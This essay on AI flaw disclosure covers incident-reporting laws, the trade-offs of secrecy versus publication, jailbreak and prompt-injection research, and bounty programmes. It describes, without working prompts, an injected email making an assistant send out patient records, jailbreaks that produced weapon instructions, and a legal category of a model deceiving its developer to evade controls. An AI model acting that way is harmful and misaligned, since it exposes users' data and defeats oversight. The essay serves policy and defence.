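Laws aimed specifically at advanced AI mostly cover disasters. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. An incident is serious, whether or not an attacker caused it, if it leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious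 harm to property or the environment.

The Act requires the provider to report "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models adds deadlines for the first report. Signatories have two days if their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of the model's parameters, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harm. The authorities must keep private any trade secrets and other confidential information in these reports.

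California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computing power used in training. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The main categories are:

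- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's parameters that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning the kind of event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

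These thresholds are so high that an incident like the Medicare breach would probably not qualify, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far from catastrophic. A prompt injection that stole the contents of a thousand inboxes would probably not qualify either. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, so journalists cannot obtain them by request. The emergency office will publish anonymised summaries each year, beginning in 2027.

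New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Its deadline is stricter than the one in California's law, but the two laws have a similar purpose. Neither gives users a general right to hear about a flaw they need to patch.

### The same flaw in an installed and a hosted assistant

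Suppose an Irish company sells dental practices an assistant that answers patients' emails. Both the assistant and the small model it uses run on the practices' own computers. An attacker hides instructions in an email, and the assistant sends patient records to the attacker. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the company becomes reasonably certain that this has happened at 30 practices in several EU countries. It releases a fix on Friday 5 March.

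Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the company must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and a final report by 19 March. It must also tell the 30 affected practices and should tell its other customers, who are still running the vulnerable version.

The practices have their own duties because they are the controllers of their patients' data. If a practice first learns of the theft from the company's email at noon on Tuesday, it has until noon on Friday to notify its data protection authority. Dental records are health data, so the practice will probably also have to tell the patients. The laws on the most powerful AI models do not apply to a model this small.

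Both conditions of the disclosure rule are met, so the company should publish a notice. The law won't require one for another nine months, when the duty to publish fixed flaws begins.

Now suppose everything is the same except that the practices use the assistant in a web browser, and the model and the patient records are on the company's servers.

| Duty | Installed assistant | Hosted assistant |
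|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act report | Yes, starting within 24 hours | Probably not |
| Company tells the practices | Yes, under the Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, under the GDPR |
| Practices report the data breach | Yes, within 72 hours of learning of it | Yes, on the same terms |
| Practices tell patients | Probably, because the risk is high | Probably |
| NIS2 report | Not because of the product itself | Yes, if the company is large enough and the incident is significant |
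| Publish the flaw once fixed, if this happened after December 2027 | Yes, if the product is new or substantially modified | Probably not |

The company now handles patient data on the practices' behalf, so the GDPR requires it to tell them about the breach without undue delay. If it is too small for NIS2, it may not have to tell any cybersecurity authority. Data protection authorities in several countries could receive 30 reports about stolen dental records, and none would need to describe how the assistant was tricked.

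The disclosure rule would still require a public notice, because an attacker exploited the flaw and users were affected. The legal difference comes entirely from how the company delivers its product. If it also offered a phone app that relied on the same servers, the Cyber Resilience Act would probably apply again, and the early warning would be due on Tuesday morning.

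## Why keep other flaws from the public?

The disclosure rule lets a developer keep a flaw from the public if nobody has exploited it and users can do nothing about it. The main argument is that publication would help attackers more than the people they might attack. Someone who reads about an unfixed flaw in a hosted chatbot can try to exploit it immediately, while the chatbot's users can only wait for the provider to fix it. If the provider already knows about the flaw, publication does little to protect users except push the provider to fix it sooner.

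### When secrecy helps

Security experts have long disagreed about secrecy. Programmers often say there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire tried to explain when each side is right. He distinguished four cases, based on how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

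| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: outsiders inspect and improve public code | Public domain: information that is already easy to find |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: the FBI and CIA exchange intelligence | Military: an army reveals where its booby traps are |

An unfixed flaw in a hosted model is closest to the military case. Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders more when a product has many outside users and nobody can reach only the friendly ones or order them to install defences. People who have downloaded a free coding agent fit that description well. The provider of a hosted model is more like a military commander, because it can install a fix for everyone at once.

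Secrecy works less well if attackers can keep trying. Swire (2001) used the example of a pit covered with leaves in an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*. The first trespasser may fall in, but their friends will walk around it. Anyone with an account on a hosted model can easily try many prompts and tell others what worked, so attackers may well find a flaw that has been kept secret.

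But unlike most software makers, the provider can watch people test its defences, close their accounts, and change its filters without telling anyone. Swire's landowner could similarly fill in old pits and dig new ones between attacks.

Swire also compared the pit with a hidden camera, which can record many intruders without any of them learning where it is. A provider therefore has good reason to keep its detection methods secret even when it publishes a flaw. It can tell customers that an intruder copied their conversations without revealing how it detected the intruder.

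### Why flaws in models may favour attackers

Many arguments for openness in AI come from computer security, where publication has a good record. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned against assuming that the same arguments hold for AI. They were writing about research that people could misuse, such as GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in stages in 2019, but most of their reasoning also applies to flaws.

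Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would get the information anyway and whether they could use it. Publication makes the most difference to people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the information but not to discover it. Outside that zone, an intelligence agency may not need a public notice, and a beginner may not be able to follow one. Publishing a working exploit is much riskier than announcing that a flaw exists, because the exploit lets beginners attack too. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against considering only the most capable attackers, since many criminals could not find a flaw alone even if one government could.

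For defenders, it matters whether a fix exists and how easily it spreads. Makers of ordinary software can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch usually removes the flaw completely and reaches users over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. A jailbreak that the model's developer cannot fix is more like the master-key flaw than a software bug.

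"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) tentatively concludes that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. The main reason it gives is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which nobody can patch. This is a good reason to be careful about publishing a jailbreak that helps people commit fraud. It matters little for a bug that shows one customer's conversations to another, because that is a software error that can be fixed in the usual way.

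The UK government gave similar advice in 2023. It noted that sharing a flaw can alert attackers, but also potential victims and people who can build defences. It also said that a lot depends on how easy the flaw is to fix. If the fix will take a very long time, or none is possible, public reporting "may not be justified". The government still suggested that companies publish the protocols they use to decide whom to tell, and general lessons from the reports they receive.

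Lohn and Hoffman, who wanted disclosure to focus more on users, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. If a flaw can't be fixed, users can still take precautions, such as turning off facial recognition on their phones. Even when a fix exists, it may not be worth installing, because a defence against one attack can make another easier. For example, training a system to spot a hidden tank may make it easier to trick into seeing a tank that isn't there.

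Lohn and Hoffman also worried about a UK government policy of not disclosing flaws in software that is unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design". The government reasoned that fixing a single flaw in such software brings no security benefit. They pointed out that the same logic could leave users of many AI systems unaware of the risks they were taking.

Asking what users can do resolves much of this disagreement. The user of a jailbroken chatbot is often the attacker, and the victims have no settings to change. But a business whose email assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection can disconnect it from the inbox. The disclosure rule would require a public notice in that case, because only the business can take that precaution. Withholding news of a flaw is easiest to defend when no one outside the AI company could do anything useful with it.

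### A simple test

A little arithmetic shows when publication would reduce the number of victims. Let *a* be the share of exposed users who protect themselves after a public notice. Let *e0* be the chance that an attacker harms an exposed user if the developer says nothing, and *e1* the chance that an attacker harms an unprotected user after publication. Publication reduces harm if:

**(1 − a) × e1 < e0**

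The left side is the risk averaged over all users, including those who are now safe. The table applies the test to three flaws, each with 100,000 exposed users. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

| Flaw | a | e0 | e1 | Victims if the developer stays silent | Victims if it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed tool with an update available | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
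| Hosted model, not yet fixed | 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Flaw that attackers are already exploiting | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 5,000 | 4,200 |

In the first example, publication triples the risk to anyone who ignores the notice, but only 20,000 people do. Six percent of them, or 1,200, become victims, compared with 2,000 if the developer had kept quiet. In the second, users can't protect themselves, so the notice helps only attackers and adds 4,000 victims.

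In the third example, attackers already know about the flaw, so they learn relatively little from publication and the risk rises only from 5 to 6 percent. Publishing therefore prevents 800 cases of harm even though only 30 percent of users protect themselves. Past exploitation matters partly because it reduces how much attackers can learn from a notice.

The test can also be expressed as a limit on how much publication may increase the risk to users who don't protect themselves. If 80 percent of users protect themselves, publication is worthwhile as long as it multiplies the risk to the others by less than five. If 30 percent do, the limit is about 1.4. If nobody can, any increase in risk makes publication harmful.

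This helps explain why Lohn and Hoffman favoured publishing more exploits, since they assumed that most attacks were too unreliable to do much harm. If publication raised the risk only from 2 to 2.2 percent, it would be worthwhile if about a tenth of users took precautions, but if it tripled the risk, two-thirds of users would have to do so.

Their assumption looks weaker now, at least for jailbreaks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most did not get past the safety classifiers that now screen the models' conversations. But when a jailbreak worked, the most capable models lost little of their ability, so an attacker with a working jailbreak can use a very capable system.

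### How realistic are the numbers?

Nobody has measured these three quantities for flaws in AI models, but research on ordinary software gives some idea of them. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws that went through a limited disclosure process. After full disclosure, the first attack tended to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. This supports the assumption that *e1* is higher than *e0*.

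However, the total volume of attacks was about the same, so a threefold increase in risk may be too pessimistic. The comparison is also with limited disclosure rather than silence, and not every attack harms someone. The effect was stronger when many flaws became public at once, possibly because attackers take advantage of overworked security staff. A developer that can choose when to publish might therefore avoid a week when another company releases a very large batch of updates.

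The risk of keeping a flaw secret also changes over time. Nandkumar's *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* reports that attacks on secret flaws slowly increase until publication and then fall rapidly. A developer that expects to repair a flaw on Friday can reasonably use a low value for *e0*, but should no longer use that value if the flaw is still there a year later.

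The share of users who protect themselves may be much lower than 80 percent. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked internet addresses running Ollama, a tool for running models on one's own computers. For each of five publicly known flaws, 0.43 to 2.90 percent of the addresses with an outdated version had upgraded by mid-February 2026. Between 30 and 65 percent had disappeared. Some of their owners may have shut Ollama down or moved it behind a firewall, while others may just have changed address.

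If only 3 percent of the installed tool's users protected themselves and the other numbers stayed the same, publication would produce 5,820 victims, compared with 2,000 under silence. If we generously count every address that disappeared as protected, the share could reach about 68 percent, and publication would produce 1,920 victims, slightly fewer than silence.

This is a problem for the rule that developers should publish whenever users must act. The best reply is that *e0* would probably not stay at 2 percent, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the update. People who run Ollama may also be unusually slow to update, since many try it as an experiment and forget about it. But with upgrade rates this low, automatic updates or a warning inside the program would raise *a* more than a better-written advisory would.

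The test also gives every victim the same weight. Publishing a flaw would pass the test if it saved a thousand people from spam but helped one person build a weapon, even though that would be a terrible decision. When a jailbreak can help someone build a weapon, the people at risk are the general public, who mostly can't protect themselves, so *a* is close to zero no matter how many of the model's users read the notice.

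### When the fix is complete but other models share the flaw

Once a provider has completely repaired a hosted model, *e0* and *e1* are both zero, so publication can no longer expose the model's users to that flaw. The best remaining reason for secrecy is that other models may have a similar flaw. Another is that the repair may be less complete than it looks.

The evidence that repairs last is fairly encouraging for jailbreaks that are already public. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced 11 published methods, tested them on 12 Llama and GPT models, and found that they succeeded less often on newer models. The study counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave a complete and relevant answer to the harmful question, a stricter standard than some earlier studies used. The result does not show that developers fixed each method individually, because general improvements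 in training could have the same effect. It also does not show that the older models, which people can still download, have become safer.

Jailbreaks also transfer between models, but not reliably. *JailBound* (2026) tested prompts that worked on one open-weight Qwen model against other models. On average, they succeeded 24 percent of the time on one Llama model and 56.5 percent on a larger Qwen model. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI were the most resistant, with Google's Gemini models in between. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, reports an average success rate of about 43 percent for the method that transferred best, and warns that weaker models without comparable safeguards are at greater risk. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that success on a second model depends on how strong the jailbreak is and how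 similarly the two models represent their inputs.

Prompt injection can spread in the same way. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that most attacks in a public competition were specific to one model and one task, but a significant minority worked on others with minimal changes. One of these attacks, tested on models that are now old, caused violations in 58 percent of the tasks on one Gemini model and 33 percent on models from two other companies.

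In a later competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) that every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several families. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, so the results may overstate how easily attacks transfer without being adapted, though real attackers can adapt their attacks too.

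A developer that has fixed a jailbreak in its own model may still endanger other companies' users by publishing it. Suppose a second company's hosted model has the same flaw and 100,000 users. With the illustrative numbers for an unfixed hosted flaw, there would be 2,000 victims if the first developer stayed silent and 6,000 if it published. There would be none if it warned the second company privately and that company fixed its model before anyone attacked. A private warning is better than both silence and publication here, so publication should be compared with a private warning rather than with silence.

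The second company may need time, especially if other businesses distribute its product. *Aftershock* (2026) measured this kind of delay for security fixes to Linux, which Google's Android uses. The median time from the original fix to the version that included it was 21.5 days for one group of Android versions and 181 days for Google's Pixel phones, although the Pixel figure comes from only eight cases. AI companies that host their own models can move faster, but a business that has modified an open-weight model may be as slow as a phone maker.

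This reason for secrecy should no longer apply once the other developers have fixed the flaw or have had a fair chance to. The first developer can then publish without much added risk. Full details of a jailbreak that still works on open-weight copies might never be safe to publish, but the developer could describe the general problem.

Some flaws exist at only one company. If a provider misconfigures one of its own servers and then corrects the setting, no other company's customers are at risk. The provider could still reasonably argue that frequent notices about problems that need no action would teach customers to ignore the important ones. It may also want to protect trade secrets or avoid embarrassment, but *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* rightly treats competitive motives separately from security. The provider could avoid most of the burden on customers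 by listing repaired flaws on its website without emailing anyone.

### When a notice comes too late

Sometimes a provider fixes a flaw after attackers have exploited it, and the victims can do nothing to limit the damage. For example, an attacker may have copied a patient's conversations with a health chatbot, and the patient cannot make the attacker forget them. By the arithmetic above, a notice would achieve nothing because it would prevent no harm.

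The disclosure rule still requires publication here, but the justification has to be redress and the patient's right to know, rather than prevention. The patient may be able to claim compensation or complain to a regulator, but only after learning what happened. The right to know includes being able to decide whether to trust the provider again. People who were not affected have the same interest, though a weaker one, because they are deciding whether to tell the chatbot about their own health.

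These reasons support telling the victims before the public and in more detail. They also support a public notice if the provider can't identify all the victims, or if customers need to compare the records of different providers. But they don't require the provider to publish anything that would help someone repeat the attack.

The decision is harder when attackers are exploiting a flaw that the provider has not yet fixed and users can't avoid. If nobody could protect themselves from the exploited flaw in the table, silence would lead to 5,000 victims and publication to 6,000. Read literally, the rule would still require the provider to publish.

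The provider can usually avoid this choice by switching off the vulnerable feature until it has a fix. Customers will notice, and the provider can tell them it has suspended the feature for security reasons without saying where the flaw is. If the feature is too important to switch off, as it might be in a hospital, a short delay before notifying the public seems justified. The provider should still warn known victims privately during the delay.

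### Who hears about the flaw instead

Keeping a flaw from the public need not mean keeping it inside one company. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which all its member companies had signed by March 2025, is the main formal arrangement for telling other AI developers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members can share three types of information:

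- vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other ways around a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as who may be trying to gain unauthorised access to a model, and how;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance by helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Before the agreement, the Forum had helped notify researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks. The agreement added legal protections and let members share such material confidentially. Competitors who exchange sensitive information risk violating competition law, so without those protections a company's lawyers might have advised against sending a jailbreak to a rival.

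The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* says that members have since shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, among other things, and that this has helped them make their models safer. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks members shared, how quickly they shared them, or how many flaws the recipients fixed. The Forum could publish totals and typical repair times without describing any flaw, which would make its claim much easier to assess.

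The agreement also leaves gaps. Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum limits it to major risks to national security and public safety. A flaw that lets an attacker read one customer's emails might not qualify, even if several companies' assistants have it. Only members could take part in 2025. The Forum now plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of the most advanced models. A small business that runs a modified open-weight model would probably still not be told about the flaws members share.

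Governments can fill some of these gaps by warning organisations that compete with the developer or have no contract with it. The Forum says it aims to build further channels with governments as needed. But a government may want to use a flaw for its own intelligence work, and each agency that receives the details adds to the risk of a leak.

The organisers of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe shared different results with different audiences. They published the testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model but not on any of the closed models. Each participating AI company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. Only the US government's CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute received everything.

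This division fits the argument for limited disclosure well. The companies could repair their own models, the two institutes could look for weaknesses common to the whole industry, and the public learned how often each model had failed. A business choosing an assistant could use those failure rates without seeing working attacks on the closed models. The arrangement served people running the Qwen model least well, because the organisers published attacks that worked on it and nobody could repair their copies for them.

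## What is lost when flaws stay secret?

The case for secrecy depends mostly on how many people attackers would harm before the developer fixes the flaw, and it leaves out some slower harms. A developer that expects no publicity may take longer to fix the flaw, and other people may find it in the meantime. Customers may choose a product without knowing how often it fails, and other developers may make the same mistake. Publishing part of the information can reduce these harms, though attackers also learn something from it.

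### Slower repairs

A company has less reason to hurry a fix if nobody outside knows about the flaw. The best evidence for this comes from ordinary software. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) uses records from the CERT Coordination Center and SecurityFocus to estimate how disclosure affects the time vendors take to release a patch. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public.

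Suppose a vendor has a 2 percent chance of finishing a patch on any given day while the flaw is secret. Publication would raise that chance to nearly 5 percent, and the median wait would fall from about 34 days to about 14. These numbers are illustrative, but *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the research, estimated that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

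Vendors also responded faster to flaws that the CERT Coordination Center had handled. The 2006 version suggests that the centre had better contacts with vendors and that they valued its analysis. If so, a good intermediary can speed up repairs even before the public learns of a flaw.

Rivals can create similar pressure. When several vendors have the same flaw, the first to release a patch reveals the flaw in the others' products. In *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005) estimated that this threat brought patches forward by about 24 days, and that competition for customers, who can compare how quickly the makers of similar products respond, brought them forward by about 52 days.

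The evidence is less solid than these figures make it seem. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed Arora and his coauthors' data from 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, publicly disclosed flaws took longer to patch than privately disclosed ones. The blog's author suggests this is because researchers tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors repair those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the author concludes that private disclosure made patches take 35 percent longer, or 63 percent in a later version of the model.

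However, that conclusion appears to rest on a misreading of the model. In this kind of model, a positive coefficient normally means that the patch arrives sooner, so the published figures would imply that private disclosure sped up repairs. The model also explains little of the variation between flaws. The reanalysis therefore doesn't support the original finding, and it is a reason to be less confident about the size of the effect.

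It is also unclear how far these findings apply to AI models, since the studies cover software from more than twenty years ago. Some of the pressure they measured would be weaker for hosted models. A provider that repairs its own servers doesn't reveal the flaw in a rival's model, because nobody outside can see what changed. Customers also can't punish a provider for a slow repair they never learn about. However, a provider can sometimes adjust a filter within hours, which leaves less delay for publicity to shorten. If fixing the flaw requires retraining the model, publicity may only push the provider to block the published example.

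This evidence includes no comparable study of AI developers, but it does include anecdotes. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, at the address the company gives for reporting problems with its models. He included screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave report that he received only an automated reply. The company may have fixed the problem without telling him, but he had no way to know. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many leading developers and has better contacts. Even so, the developers set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding.

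A company may also have a legal reason to ignore a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a model's risks could help someone who sues the company prove negligence.

The best reply to this objection is that the threat of publicity can put pressure on a company even if no one publishes, as long as the person who found the flaw may do so after an agreed period. Coordinated disclosure works this way, and it fits the disclosure rule well if there is a deadline. But a permanent non-disclosure agreement removes the threat. The threat is also missing when employees find the flaw, because they usually can't publish it.

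### Other people find the same flaw

Secrecy protects users only until an attacker finds the flaw independently. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, went unnoticed for more than two years, and then two teams found it within days of each other. Researchers have tried to measure how often different people independently find the same flaw.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits for unfixed flaws, dating from 2002 to 2016. They estimated that outsiders would discover and disclose about 5.7 percent of such a stockpile within a year. According to CyberScoop, the share was 0.87 percent after 90 days, a common deadline for vendors, and 40 percent after 14 years. Exploits lasted 6.9 years on average.

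Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) reached a higher figure in *Taking Stock*. They examined more than 2,600 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, and found that 12.7 percent had been reported independently by at least two parties. The rate ranged from 10.8 percent for Chrome to 21.9 percent for Android. These are corrected figures, because the first version of the paper wrongly counted some duplicates from Google's automated testing and some repeated reports from the same person.

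The two teams counted different things. Ablon and Bogart count a rediscovery only when the flaw becomes public, so they miss a criminal who finds the same flaw and secretly uses it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes a similar point and notes that the collection is small and may not be typical. The blogger hboeck adds that a company may agree to share such data only if it expects to like the result. Herr and his coauthors used flaws that people had reported to vendors. Many of those people search the same popular products for the same rewards, so they may find the same flaws more often than a criminal and a researcher would.

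Even a low rediscovery rate matters to a developer that keeps many flaws secret. Suppose it has 20 unfixed flaws, and outsiders are equally likely to find each one. If outsiders find and disclose 5.7 percent of such flaws each year, there is a 69 percent chance that they find and disclose at least one of the 20 within a year. If they eventually rediscover 12.7 percent, the chance that they find at least one is 93 percent.

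Herr and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of rediscoveries of Chrome and Android flaws came within a month of the first report. This may be because a new tool or technique leads several people to the same flaw at once, or because a repair often ends the chance of rediscovery. Either way, a developer that plans to keep a flaw secret for three months while it works on a fix can't assume that the first few weeks are safe.

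Both estimates predate AI tools that search code for flaws. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway. She argues that advanced models now find exploitable flaws at unprecedented speed and scale, and calls for much faster repairs. If many people run similar tools on the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws.

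This possibility has divided open-source maintainers. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley wrote to a security mailing list that language models had brought his projects a seemingly endless flood of reports. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a researcher had found with a language model, and to stop keeping such flaws under embargo. He also worried that AI companies might train their models on what maintainers typed while working on a secret flaw, which could help other users find it.

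Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that it depends on how much work the discovery took. Almost anyone could find a flaw that turned up using a small model on a home computer, but not one that took tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. He was less concerned about training, because the list allows an embargo of at most 14 days, much less time than it takes to train a large model. He also doubted that abandoning embargoes would produce fixes any sooner, because AI has made flaws easier to find without making them as easy to fix, and emergency announcements interrupt the programmers fixing them.

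Jacob Bachmeyer took the other side in a May exchange with ROI AI (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. He argued that keeping a flaw secret takes effort, which can delay the patch. If someone else can run the same tool, the maintainers may gain nothing from that effort. ROI AI, writing from a company's sales address, answered that public reports put maintainers under pressure and show attackers what to do. Another participant, Alan Coopersmith, thought that the maintainers of the Linux kernel and several widely used internet address servers seemed to agree with Stanley.

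Bachmeyer's most useful suggestion was to treat a duplicate report as a reason to drop the embargo and fix the flaw faster. A developer can do this without deciding how good AI tools are. One report may come from an unusually skilled researcher, but a second report in the same week suggests that the flaw is easy to find.

For jailbreaks, the rediscovery rate can be misleading. The many universal jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave report came from combining simple techniques that anyone could look up. With so many jailbreaks available, two people may seldom find the same one, and the measured rate could be very low. But an attacker needs only one that works, so when there are many, keeping a particular jailbreak secret or fixing it protects users very little. The developer has to make the whole class of jailbreaks harder to find.

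Defenders of the rule can reply that attackers might not rediscover a flaw, whereas publication certainly reveals it to all of them. They can add that rediscovering a flaw in a hosted model does no harm there once the provider has completely repaired it. These are good reasons to keep a flaw secret for the days or weeks that a repair takes. They are much weaker if the flaw remains after several months, because the chance that an attacker has found it keeps growing.

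### The developer judges its own case

Suppose a bank is choosing between two hosted assistants. Last year, one provider received 60 reports of serious flaws and repaired each within two days. The other received five and took three months to repair each. If nobody exploited the flaws and customers could do nothing about them, the disclosure rule did not require either provider to publish anything, so the bank cannot tell which one handles reports better.

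Researchers and officials also need reliable information to judge how serious a flaw is. Without it, a government can overreact to one jailbreak or overlook a much worse one. When the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak, developers had no shared scale for measuring a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic later published one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

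Outsiders currently rely on rough substitutes, such as the safety grades that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gives AI companies. In summer 2026 it gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. Those grades cover far more than how companies handle flaws, so they would not help the bank much.

The developer also decides whether the two conditions apply, by investigating whether anyone exploited the flaw and judging whether customers could do anything useful about it. Publishing would embarrass the developer, so even an honest company can wrongly decide a close case in its own favor.

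Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the private bounty programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for jailbreaks that could help someone make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. It isn't clear whether a participant whose jailbreak also works on another company's model may warn that company.

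Developers rate the severity of flaws reported in their own models, often by criteria they don't publish. One company may give its highest rating to a jailbreak that another considers minor. Each has a reason to give low ratings, because it likes to announce that its model withstood outside testing.

There is a good case for some of this secrecy. A model's answer about making a weapon, for example, stays dangerous even after the company fixes the jailbreak that produced it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that agreements should cover such material. They object to agreements that stop a researcher from ever mentioning, even in general terms, that a jailbreak existed and how long the company took to fix it.

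Companies could also argue that they know their own safeguards best, and that a very detailed grading scale for weapons-related answers would show attackers which information is most valuable. Neither argument justifies keeping the whole scale secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask only for enough detail that a specialist in biology or cybersecurity could check whether a report meets the scale's criteria.

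Anthropic's new programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 shows that a more open arrangement is possible. It accepts reports from anyone, without a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they are free to tell other affected companies. The programme pays nothing and covers only one type of jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have both spent years on the researcher's side of these disputes, infer that Anthropic created it because of the government's intervention, rather than because cyberattacks are a greater danger than biological weapons.

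Google doubts that a disclosure programme suits jailbreaks and directs people to the feedback tools inside its products. They can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it as unsafe, or fill in a form to report illegal content. Neither option lets them explain the method that produced the answer, and Google doesn't promise to act. These tools may help Google spot common problems across millions of conversations, but they are a poor way to report a single method that defeats the model's safeguards.

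Too much secrecy can also lead to uncontrolled publication, because researchers who refuse to sign an agreement or don't get into a bounty programme may post their jailbreaks on social media. Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid ways to report jailbreaks, a malicious researcher might sell one on the black market.

The strongest argument against giving buyers a full list of flaws is that it could mislead them. A company that looks hard for flaws will find more than one that barely looks, so the more careful company could appear less safe. Independent tests, such as the competition in which Dziemian and colleagues compared 13 models, give a fairer comparison because everyone attacks the models under the same rules. But such a test only measures how a model performs that month, so the bank can't use it to predict how its provider will respond to a report next year.

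### Other developers repeat the mistake

When a developer publishes a flaw in ordinary software, programmers elsewhere can check whether they have made the same mistake. Catalogues of individual flaws have also led to a shared list of underlying weaknesses, which programmers and teachers can use without studying every case. Cattell and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI had no agreed equivalent, only several competing lists of possible harms.

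By one count, the CVE catalogue had just two records for flaws in machine-learning systems. Researchers had also found a way around a Cylance security product that used machine learning to detect malicious software. The CERT Coordination Center published a note about it, but the flaw did not receive a CVE number. Anyone building a similar product who searched only the CVE catalogue would have missed it.

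Private warnings can make up for some of this loss. For example, members of the Frontier Model Forum can tell each other about jailbreaks. But a company can't warn a developer it has never heard of, or one that doesn't exist yet, and students won't learn to avoid a mistake that only a few large companies know about.

Cattell and colleagues propose a system called coordinated flaw disclosure, which would extend the practice of reporting security flaws to problems such as bias. It has four new parts:

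- The developer expands the model card, the document that accompanies a model, to explain in detail what the model is for and where its limits are. This gives everyone a standard for deciding whether a surprising result is a flaw.
- That standard can grow to include common uses that the developer did not foresee. If many doctors start using a general chatbot to summarise patients' notes, the developer can no longer dismiss their reports as misuse.
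- An independent panel settles disputes between the developer and the person who reported the flaw.
- Automated checks help to confirm that other people can reproduce the problem.

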